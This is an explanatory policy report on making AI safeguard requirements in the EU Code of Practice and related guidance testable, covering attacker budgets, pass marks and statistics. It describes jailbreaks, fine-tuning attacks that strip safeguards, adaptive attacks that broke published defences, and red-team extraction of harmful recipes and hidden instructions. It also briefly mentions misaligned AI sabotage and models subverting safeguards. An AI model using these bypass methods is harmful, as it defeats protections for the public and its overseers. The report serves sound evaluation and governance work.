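# Turning policy language on AI safeguards into testable technical requirements

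## What the policy texts ask for

An AI safeguard is a technical measure that keeps people from using a model for a specified harm, or keeps the model from doing that harm itself. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter user inputs and model outputs, and keep some models off the open market. Legislators and security agencies want these measures to withstand people who try to defeat them, but they describe this in general terms such as "robust", "appropriate", "secure by default" or, in looser public debate, "stronger than guardrails". Nobody can test whether a safeguard is "robust" until someone decides which attacks count and how often they may succeed. This gap is common. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents from Europe, the United States and Asia and finds detailed structural requirements for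 risk assessment but too little guidance on how to carry them out.

### Weights, training and two ways to attack a model

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program that uses them to continue a text. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word. The model may learn anything the text contains, including chemistry and computer security. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and to teach it to decline some of them. Fine-tuning usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training, so it also appeals to attackers.

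Users of a hosted model send text to servers run by the developer or a partner and get text back, without access to the weights. The developer can monitor the traffic, filter inputs and outputs, close accounts, and fix a weakness for all users at once. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot see most of what people do with it and cannot recall copies.

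A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards without changing its weights, for instance by presenting the request as fiction or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. A fine-tuning attack changes the weights by training the model further, on examples of compliance with requests it used to refuse or on material that restores knowledge the developer had removed. Anyone who holds the weights can do this in private and as often as they like. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of their hosted models, so hosted models can be attacked this way too, though the developer can then inspect the training data.

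### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but it sets no thresholds for meeting these duties.

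The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns those duties into ten commitments. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

Independent experts wrote the Code, which is voluntary and was published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and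 OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all of which have published the weights of large models, are not on the list. A company that Article 55 covers must still comply with it if it does not sign, but has to show compliance another way.

Signing does not prove compliance either, because Samwald and colleagues state in the opening objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, judges compliance. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Enforcement powers, such as requests for information, access to models and recalls, followed on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into line. Analysts at CSET,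 a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and thought it might shape expectations elsewhere. The chapter's choice of adjectives therefore matters even though the code is voluntary.

### Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 contains the Code's most important wording on safeguards, which it calls "safety mitigations". Signatories promise mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking, and they must take into account "the model's release and distribution strategy".

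In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "including" as introducing the minimum that the preceding term requires. A safeguard that is not sufficiently robust is therefore not appropriate, whatever its other merits. The glossary does not define "sufficiently", but the surrounding commitments come closest to doing so. They say that safeguards exist to make the systemic risk acceptable, based on criteria that the developer writes and justifies in its own safety framework. Those criteria need measurable risk tiers for the four named risks and a safety margin that allows for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

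Under these provisions taken together, a safeguard is sufficiently robust if the risk stays within limits that the developer has set and defended, even with some allowance for the safeguard failing. A developer who cannot meet this condition may not proceed. But two developers with similar models could set different limits and both claim to satisfy Measure 5.1. The measure also does not specify how skilled or well-funded the attacker is, although the drafters did describe an attacker for the theft of weights.

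Because of the clause on release strategy, the requirement varies considerably between models. For a hosted model, the usual threat is the jailbreak, and the developer can respond to new ones as they appear. For an open-weight model, fine-tuning attacks should be expected, and filters on the developer's servers don't protect copies run elsewhere. The Code's cybersecurity commitment lapses once the weights are public, since they can no longer be stolen. Withdrawal and recall, which the drafters list among the remedies for unacceptable risk, work badly on files that thousands of people have already copied. The drafters were aware of the problem, as an appendix on sources of systemic risk includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", two lines below release strategies. They did not forbid open release, but on a plain reading the same words require more of a developer who releases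 the weights, because any remaining protection has to survive in the weights or alongside them.

Eight examples of safeguards follow, none of them compulsory. The first four describe things that developers widely do:

- Filtering and cleaning training data. The drafters' illustration is data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, such as reasoning traces that misreport how the model reached its answer. Leaving out texts on dangerous biology also fits the wording, although that is not the case they chose.
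- Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, usually by means of a second model called a classifier.
- Changing the model's behaviour, for example by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests or give unhelpful answers to them.
- Staging access. A developer can admit only vetted users at first, widen access as monitoring results come in, or hold back the weights "initially". Once it does publish them, this safeguard is gone for good.

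The fifth example is tools for other actors, such as a filter that a company can run alongside a model it has downloaded. The sixth is "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about the model's behaviour, meaning a number with strong backing instead of a record of failed attacks. This comes closest to a testable standard, but the drafters name no technique that would provide such guarantees. The seventh covers identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. The eighth is an open category of emerging measures, such as making a model's reasoning visible and defending against a model that tries to subvert its other safeguards.

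The Code's list omits unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose specified knowledge, and tamper-resistant training, which tries to build safeguards into the weights so that later fine-tuning has trouble undoing them. The omission is odd, since fine-tuning attacks are the first kind of pressure the drafters mention and tamper-resistant training is the measure aimed most directly at them. The Code still permits both, because the list is illustrative, its eighth category is open, and in a recital Samwald and colleagues welcome alternative means that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. But the Code does not specify how much unlearning is enough.

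The same recital favours targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A safeguard that blocks half of legitimate medical uses would fit poorly with that aim, though "unduly" is another term with no numerical threshold.

### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

The Code's glossary defines and ranks its terms for quality. Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate the risk. State of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Appropriate means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", and a provider may meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or something newer than both.

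If most providers accept a certain type of input filter as the best defence against questions about pathogens, that filter is best practice. If a research group then demonstrates a better filter that hardly anyone has adopted, the new one is the state of the art. Samwald and colleagues say in their first recital that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. Few safeguards against determined attackers will conclusively rule out a risk, so the exception looks narrow.

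The two lower standards, "best practice" and "state of the art", are comparative. They measure a safeguard against what other companies do and what researchers have shown, so even the best filter in the world may meet them and still be broken in an afternoon. Best practice also depends on what a small group of providers is willing to accept, which gives those providers some influence over the standard they must meet. Both standards change over time. A safeguard that counted as state of the art in July 2025 may have been ordinary, or broken, a year later, so a claim to meet either standard needs a date. The only absolute element is the purpose included in "appropriate". If the best available safeguard still leaves the risk unacceptable, the developer has to restrict the model or withhold it.

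### "Secure by default" in software

The phrase "secure by default" came to AI from ordinary software security, where it had a fairly precise meaning. The reference point is *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in April 2023 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. It defines secure-by-default products as "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box", at no extra charge and without further steps by the user. The agencies compared this to seatbelts, which come with every new car. A customer may still loosen the settings, but the product should make clear that doing so raises the risk. The guidance distinguishes "secure by default" from "secure by design", which concerns how a manufacturer builds the product. In October 2023 the agencies expanded the guidance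 from 14 to 36 pages, a change that Wheeler summarised for the Open Source Security Foundation, and removed "default" from the title while keeping "design".

The European Union (2024) then made the idea binding for hardware and software in the Cyber Resilience Act. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell products "with a secure by default configuration", and users must be able to reset a product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product.

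It moved to AI in November 2023, when the British and American cyber agencies, NCSC and CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners from other countries. The agencies say the most secure setting should ideally be built into the system "as the only option". Where users do have a choice, the default should be "broadly secure against common threats". They also want providers to explain riskier capabilities and make users opt in to them. The guidelines are mainly for providers who use hosted models or access a model through an interface, and although they call for security testing before release, they exclude safety testing.

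Later standards kept much of the substance of "secure by default" but dropped the phrase. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), also voluntary, builds on the 2023 guidelines but uses only "secure by design". The UK took the text to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, as the starting point for a wider standard, and the resulting *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) does not contain "secure by default" either. Under both documents, developers and operators must make sure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Like Measure 5.1, this requirement does not specify the attacker, who could be one bored user or a funded team. An official who asks for an AI model to be "secure by default" is therefore borrowing a term from software guidance that the current European baseline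 standard does not define.

The phrase changes meaning in at least two ways when applied to a model's safeguards. In software, the default protects the customer from outsiders. The customer wants that protection, and one who switches it off mostly harms their own organisation. A safeguard against weapons advice protects other people from the customer, who may be trying to switch it off. Shipping with the safeguard on achieves little if that customer can turn it off, so it matters who controls the setting. The developer of a hosted model can keep that control and make the safe setting the only one, as the 2023 guidelines recommend. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change all of its settings, so its developer can't make the safe setting the only one. Being able to reset the model to its original state doesn't protect anyone from a person who prefers the altered version.

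The other change concerns the strength of protection. The software definitions set a modest standard, covering "prevalent" techniques and "common" threats. If "secure by default" keeps that meaning for AI models, a tester can check it by running a published set of well-known jailbreaks against the model as an ordinary customer receives it, without changing anything. A model could pass that test and still fail against a skilled attacker with a week to work on it, or against anyone able to fine-tune it. Officials who want protection against those attackers need to ask for it separately.

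### What "stronger than guardrails" could mean

None of these texts contains the phrase "stronger than guardrails". It is a common demand rather than a legal term, and it takes several forms. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt and Maietta argue that an organisation whose safety strategy begins and ends with guardrails "may just be managing appearances". Burt runs an AI governance company, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Burt and Maietta want broader testing and monitoring of how a model behaves in ordinary use, which would add oversight without strengthening any barrier. A much more literal version of the demand, that safeguards be impossible to bypass, arose in 2026 over Anthropic's model Fable 5.

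The UK government and ETSI both define "guardrails" as "predefined constraints or rules" that control and limit what a system outputs and how it behaves. This definition covers both refusal training and output filters, and arguably most of what Measure 5.1 lists. The demand for something stronger than guardrails could therefore mean either better guardrails or a different kind of measure, and it has at least three technical readings.

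The requirement can mean that new safeguards must be harder to bypass than the old ones. Here the attacker can only write prompts, not change the model's weights, and "harder" means that fewer prompts work or that finding one that works takes longer. To check this, testers attack the old and new safeguards with the same people, tools and hours, and compare the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the blocked behaviour.

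It can mean that the safeguard is harder to remove. Testers get the weights, along with a stated amount of data and computing power, and try to train the safeguard away. They then measure how much further training it takes before the blocked behaviour returns. This is the reading that matters for open-weight models, and for hosted ones if someone steals the weights.

It can also mean that the protection should not depend on the model's behaviour. A refusal is behaviour, so a prompt that changes the behaviour defeats it. A separate filter, missing knowledge, a tool the model cannot reach or a customer check before access can all hold even when the model would comply with a harmful request. The natural test is to swap in a helpful-only version of the model, one without refusal training, and check whether the harm is still prevented.

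A single product can satisfy some of these readings and fail others. A filter on the developer's servers may be very hard to bypass and independent of the model's behaviour, but it offers no protection against anyone who has the weights, because they can run the model without it. A model that is highly resistant to fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to a clever prompt. An official who has not said which reading is meant would have no grounds to object to a product that satisfies only one of the three.

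## The parts of a requirement that can be tested

Before a tester can check whether a safeguard is "robust", someone has to specify six things: the behaviour the safeguard must block, the attacker it must withstand, the pass mark, the share of legitimate requests it may block by mistake (over-refusal), how long the result stays valid, and the evidence outsiders will see. In this report, a "six-part requirement" is one that specifies all six. It is a working tool that no law or standard prescribes in this form. It is most similar to the five-step process in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. The institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessment, and then judge whether these measures are enough. The five steps don't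 include a pass mark or a limit on over-refusal.

A six-part requirement for a hosted model might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> The safeguard prevents ordinary customers from obtaining step-by-step instructions for making a listed pathogen more transmissible. It holds against three experienced jailbreakers who work full-time for four weeks with a budget of EUR 25,000. Fewer than 1% of their attempts succeed, at 95% confidence, and they find no universal jailbreak. The safeguard blocks at most 0.5% of ordinary biology questions. The result expires after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its filters. An independent tester gives the AI Office a log of every attempt.

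A universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour.

If any part is missing, the claim becomes very easy to meet. Without a defined behaviour, testers can't score an answer that contains half the instructions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) grades partial answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from a helpful-only version of the model. Without a defined attacker, almost any safeguard passes, since it only has to stop somebody who asks once and gives up. Without a pass mark, a developer and a regulator can look at the same 4% success rate and disagree about whether the safeguard worked.

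The limit on over-refusal prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. The expiry date is needed because a test covers one version of a model and the attacks known at the time. The number of failed attacks is weak evidence on its own, because a developer who reports 300 may have sent 300 versions of one prompt. The Code already requires some of this. Before release, signatories must send the AI Office a report that describes each safeguard, how it meets Measure 5.1 and its limitations. Samwald and colleagues also want the report to give the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. This is close to an expiry clause, but it has no date.

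### The attacker that the Code defines

The Code is specific about who might try to steal model weights. Every signatory must write a "Security Goal" that names the threat actors its security measures are meant to stop, which must include "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the attack, and who already have major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the target organisation.

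Apart from the currency, this is almost word for word the third of five attacker levels that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these levels. The lowest is one person with some professional expertise, several days and $1,000. The highest is a thousand people with years to work, up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains that such levels help because organisations that define their own security needs without a common standard can reach very different conclusions about what protection against the same attacker requires.

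Measure 5.1, on misuse, has no such figures. An appendix requires evaluators to be at least as skilled as the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" at getting dangerous capabilities out of the model, so a developer must have some attacker in mind, but doesn't have to specify how many people, weeks or euros that attacker has. Clymer and colleagues show that this can be done. They define a novice as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, and count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The table sets the Code's definition beside two parallel ones, which are illustrations, not proposals for the right numbers.

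| | Theft of weights (the Code) | Jailbreak (illustration) | Fine-tuning attack (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About ten experienced cybersecurity professionals | Three people experienced in jailbreaking | One engineer experienced in fine-tuning |
| Time | Several months | Four weeks full-time, about 480 hours in all | Four weeks full-time |
| Money | Up to EUR 1 million | Up to EUR 25,000 for accounts, queries and jailbreaks bought from others | Up to EUR 10,000 for rented computing power |
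| Starts with | Major cyberattack infrastructure | Published jailbreaks and automated attack software | The weights and 10,000 training examples on the blocked subject |
| Lacks | Access to the target organisation | The weights, and any account with special permissions | The developer's training data and a helpful-only version |

The two misuse attackers need different limits because query costs and account bans hold back the first, while only computing power, data and patience hold back the second. As computing gets cheaper, EUR 10,000 will buy a stronger attack, so a requirement meant to last should state the amount of computation as well as the price.

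### What a run of failed attacks can prove

Even if testers attack a safeguard 300 times and fail every time, the true success rate may be above zero, because 300 attempts can miss a rare weakness. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible after n failures. This bound is close to 3/n, so 300 failed attempts support a claim of "below 1%" and nothing stronger, while 30 support only "below 10%". If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the testers would need roughly 475 attempts in total, with no further success, to bring it back to 1%.

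Few attackers stop after one attempt, so a low success rate per attempt can still give them a high chance of succeeding at least once. If 1% of attempts succeed, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 100 attempts and 95% over 300. Software makes it easy to try this many times. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a red team (testers who play the attacker) at the AI Security Institute that used an algorithm to send a model thousands of questions and prompts, until the model produced a recipe for a lethal mixture. To hold an attacker with 1,000 attempts to a 5% chance of success overall, a safeguard would have to fail only about once in 20,000 attempts. Testers would need nearly 60,000 attempts without a failure to show that.

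A pass mark per attempt therefore means little unless the requirement also sets the number of attempts the attacker gets. Officials want to know how likely the attacker is to succeed at least once within the whole budget. Measuring that takes a lot of work, because each four-week campaign counts as a single trial. Showing that fewer than 10% of campaigns succeed would require about 30 teams to try and all of them to fail. At 480 hours per team, that is 14,400 hours of skilled work.

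These calculations assume that attempts are independent. Small variations on one prompt tend to fail together, so a tester may learn little more from 300 of them than from one. Samwald and colleagues include "large enough sample sizes" and statistical power among the signs of a valid evaluation, but they let the evaluator choose the sizes.

### Several layers and an attacker who adapts

Developers often combine safeguards, such as refusal training and an output filter. If each misses 5% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). If they fail on the same requests, together they still miss 5%, and the second safeguard adds nothing. The separate rates don't show how much the failures overlap, so testers have to attack the complete system.

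Independence is a poor assumption when an attacker learns from failed attempts. The 0.25% figure applies to requests drawn at random, but an attacker looks for requests that both layers handle badly. A request written in a homemade code might be one, if the developer trained both layers mainly on plain English. The attacker may also get past the layers one at a time. At 5% per attempt, getting past the refusal training takes 20 attempts on average. If the attacker can tell which layer blocked a request, and the trick that worked on the first layer keeps working, getting past the filter should take another 20. That makes about 40 attempts, compared with 400 for requests drawn at random.

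Image recognition researchers ran into this problem years before it arose with chatbots. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and within the agreed limits on the attacker. It also recommends scoring each test item by the attack that worked best on it, instead of averaging over attacks. If three methods each succeed on 10% of harmful requests, with no overlap, the average is 10%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 30%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

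Adaptive attacks also break defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used them to break 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. But adapting an attack doesn't always improve it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. It tested eight defences against three attack methods, and the adaptive version did worse than the ordinary one in eight of the 24 combinations. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the search algorithm misleading feedback while remaining weak. A careful tester runs both versions and uses the result of the more successful attack for each request.

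### Hours to the first bypass

Because a success rate depends so much on how the attacker chooses attempts, it helps to also measure how many hours a skilled person needs to find the first bypass. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses which measurements could be used to set a threshold for a given level of risk, so that release decisions become transparent. Its proposal is based on how much effort an attacker needs.

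Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, spell out the method in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each red teamer's results form a curve showing how many harmful requests the model has answered after a given number of hours. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer leaves the red teamers' accounts open and adds a time penalty whenever a real user would have been banned. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. The developer then compares the resulting hours with the time novices would be willing to spend. On this view, a safeguard that can be broken can still succeed if getting past it takes more time than the model's help would save.

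The AI Security Institute's own tests show how much the time needed to break a model's safeguards can vary. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* links the strongest safeguards to longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of malicious request, and mentions a 40-fold difference. According to The Star, the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. A pass-or-fail test would give the same result for a model broken in ten minutes and one broken in six hours.

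The number of hours needed to break a safeguard depends on who is attacking and on luck. If teams need 100 hours on average and are equally likely to succeed at any moment, about a quarter of them will succeed within the first 30 hours, so one team's result proves little. The figure also describes only the first attacker. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the next person needs only minutes. RAND makes a similar point about state hackers, for whom one more attack takes far fewer resources than developing the method did. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer responds to this risk by paying for reports of jailbreaks and updating the model and its filters every 24 hours, which works only for hosted models.

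Nasr and colleagues don't count the resources an attacker uses. They assume plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. That standard is reasonable for researchers comparing defences, but an official worried mainly about a lone novice has good reason to care about the resources an attack requires.

### The case against fixed requirements

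Critics of numerical requirements point out that the numbers become outdated as attacks improve, and that a developer can train a model to pass a known test without making it safer. A rule written for one design may also make no sense for another. For example, a minimum detection rate for filters is useless for a model that never learned the dangerous material. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's real needs and towards a checklist, while people can follow an overly flexible one faithfully and still have inadequate security.

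*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that regulators should mostly regulate how firms manage risk. Under such "management-based" rules, a firm must identify the risks of its own systems, write and follow a plan to reduce them, keep monitoring, and open its records to auditors. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for uniform rules, and that firms know far more about them than regulators do. They cite lower toxic air pollution in American states that required prevention plans, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the government required food-safety plans. The comparison is weaker for catastrophic misuse. Food poisoning is common enough for a regulator to see whether the plans work, but a plan against AI-assisted bioweapons could be worthless for years before anyone found out.

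Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, reject technical guarantees for a different reason. They built a system of AI agents that values companies in the style of a well-known finance professor, but could not stop it from giving different answers to the same question. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of the average. They conclude that hard guarantees from the technology are "practically impossible" and that governments should regulate how people use AI, including how much variation is acceptable for each use.

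One reply to all of these critics is to specify the outcome and leave the method open. The example requirement at the start of this section doesn't mention filters or refusals, so a developer could meet it by removing the knowledge from the model or by vetting customers. The Code already works this way for weight security. It lists objectives with a standard measure for each, and lets a signatory use another measure that achieves the same objective.

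This reply answers Dhar and Sedoc fairly well. A pass mark of "below 1%, at 95% confidence" is not a hard guarantee, and specifying acceptable variation, as they recommend, requires a number. But their example concerns random variation. An investor might accept a system that is usually about right, but an attacker can rerun it until it goes wrong, so a misuse requirement has to limit the worst result the attacker can find.

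This argument is weaker against Coglianese and Crum, who anticipated it. In a footnote, they count rules on outcomes as guardrails too, and they argue that the outputs of concern are often too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for a regulator to monitor. But they accept performance tests for narrow, well-defined tasks, such as braking in a car, and they allow that a regulator might prescribe how a chatbot responds to a request for self-harm instructions. Instructions for enhancing a pathogen are similarly well defined. Harmful manipulation, another of the Code's four named risks, is harder to define because the same persuasive paragraph can be an advertisement or part of a campaign of deception. A six-part requirement suits well-defined risks, but for risks like manipulation, management rules may be the only option for now.

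A developer can also game the test by training against a fixed set of attacks, whether the rule concerns outcomes or methods, so the tester has to keep some attacks secret and invent new ones. Management rules have a similar weakness, as Coglianese and Crum acknowledge, because firms may "go through the motions" and produce plans purely for show. A declared pass mark gives an auditor who suspects this something to check. The two approaches work together if the law requires a developer to fill in and defend all six parts, and the regulator tests the result.

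### Declared thresholds in working software

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, have built something along these lines for a different part of the AI Act, the articles on high-risk systems such as those that assess creditworthiness. Their software turns the articles into 43 pass-or-fail checks, in six modules, which run automatically before release and during operation. The Act asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a number, so the provider has to declare one by a formula:

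threshold = the larger of (floor) and (baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the share of attacks that the system resists, according to the provider's documentation. The tolerance is the largest drop from the baseline that the provider will accept, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. With a baseline of 95%, a tolerance of 3 points and a floor of 90%, the system must resist 92% of attacks. The software records all three inputs and their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. The formula gives providers an incentive to claim less, since a lower baseline lowers the threshold until it reaches the floor, and much therefore depends on who chooses the floor.

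Paul and Nandy tried the software on two company systems and compared it with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. It found all eight problems the auditors confirmed in a financial advice chatbot and all four in a generator of marketing texts. The chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures the software flagged. Nobody had tested the chatbot against attackers before. A suite of 200 attacks extracted its hidden instructions 23% of the time and got prohibited advice 8% of the time, and both results failed the declared threshold. In the marketing system, a safety filter stopped 99.2% of overtly harmful texts but let through 34% of texts that were technically true but misleading, so its measured performance depended on how the blocked behaviour was defined.

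Two systems are a small sample, and Paul and Nandy measured failure against their own reading of the Act. Their robustness test is also limited, as any fixed suite is. Even if all 200 attacks had failed, the result would have supported only the claim that attacks like those succeed less than 1.5% of the time. The software doesn't cover the Code, but the AI Office could ask for the same kind of record under Measure 5.1, with the attacker's budget added to the inputs.

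## What developers promise in their published safety frameworks

The Code lets each developer write and defend its own limits on acceptable risk, so the practical meaning of "sufficiently robust" depends largely on the developer's documents. The main one is usually its safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025.

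METR checked the twelve documents for nine elements and quoted the passages that contain them. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when the company would stop a release, and eight state when it would stop developing a model. Only seven promise tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. These counts show how many frameworks address each subject, but not how demanding the frameworks are. For example, METR credits Amazon for promising "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, although Amazon takes the word "appropriate" from the Code and does not make it more specific.

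The table compares how seven of the frameworks treat biological weapons, the threat they describe most fully. The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the rest come from METR's comparison.

| Company | Edition | Capability of concern | When the company would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Must delay in two competitive situations |
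| OpenAI | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Release and development |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, as of December 2025 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected severe harm | Release and development |
| Meta | As of December 2025 | Small groups with low or moderate skill succeed at complex laboratory work | Release and development |
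| Microsoft | As of December 2025 | Help to a medium-skilled person with a known weapon, or to an expert with a new one | Release and development |
| Amazon | As of December 2025 | Guidance to malicious actors developing weapons | Release |
| xAI | As of December 2025 | Malicious use, with numerical thresholds | Release |

Most of these descriptions define the person the model would help by their scientific skill or resources. Getting past a safeguard takes a different skill, and someone with one year of biology may be an excellent jailbreaker. A developer that worries about "novices" therefore still has to decide which attacks its filters must withstand.

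Microsoft's lowest risk tier includes models that do not respond to queries about these weapons. A model could therefore end up in that tier because it refuses, even though a jailbreak might overcome the refusal. Testing a helpful-only version avoids this problem. OpenAI promises to test a version with a "negligible rate" of safety refusals, and if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, it gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do. METR lists Microsoft among the companies that promise to draw out models' full capabilities, so Microsoft's testers may take similar care.

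### Gaps between the frameworks and the Code

Of these seven frameworks, Google DeepMind's comes closest to covering the Code's four named risks, if its "misalignment" category counts as loss of control. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category for further research. Anthropic's current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research, but not cyberattacks or nuclear weapons.

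Companies can fill such gaps with separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, explains how the company's practices fit the Code and a California law. When it published this document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also says it will address elsewhere any legal requirements that go beyond its policy. An official who checks compliance with the Code therefore has to read more than a company's best-known framework.

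Part of METR's comparison is out of date because it describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced two months later. METR's entries on cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and when Anthropic would halt development no longer match the current policy. For OpenAI, METR used the 2025 version of the framework, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it would revise.

### Anthropic and OpenAI against the six-part requirement

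The next table compares the two frameworks on the six parts of a testable requirement. It also shows who decides and what happens if the standard is not met. A dash means the text sets no limit. The OpenAI column covers the body of the framework but not the appendix, which gives examples of safeguards and ways to assess them. OpenAI says these examples are not a definitive checklist.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
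|---|---|---|
| Blocked behaviour | Help that makes catastrophic harm significantly more likely | Help towards death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Attacker | Individuals and fairly small teams; for novel weapons, well-resourced teams | Novices with basic technical training; at the higher level, experts |
| Pass mark | A "strong argument"; filters at least as robust as the original ones | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
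| Over-refusal | — | — |
| Period of validity | New Risk Report every three to six months | Review if the deployment changes significantly or safeguards seem to fail |
| Evidence | Public Risk Report, with redactions | Internal Safeguards Report and public information about the safeguards |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
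| If missed | No general duty to stop | No release; at the highest level, a halt to development |

Neither company specifies how many hours or attempts an attacker has. Anthropic comes closest in a footnote on novel weapons, where its example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. For that threat, it recommends that even well-resourced attackers be unlikely to "reliably jailbreak" a model. Testing this would still require deciding how often a jailbreak must work to count as reliable.

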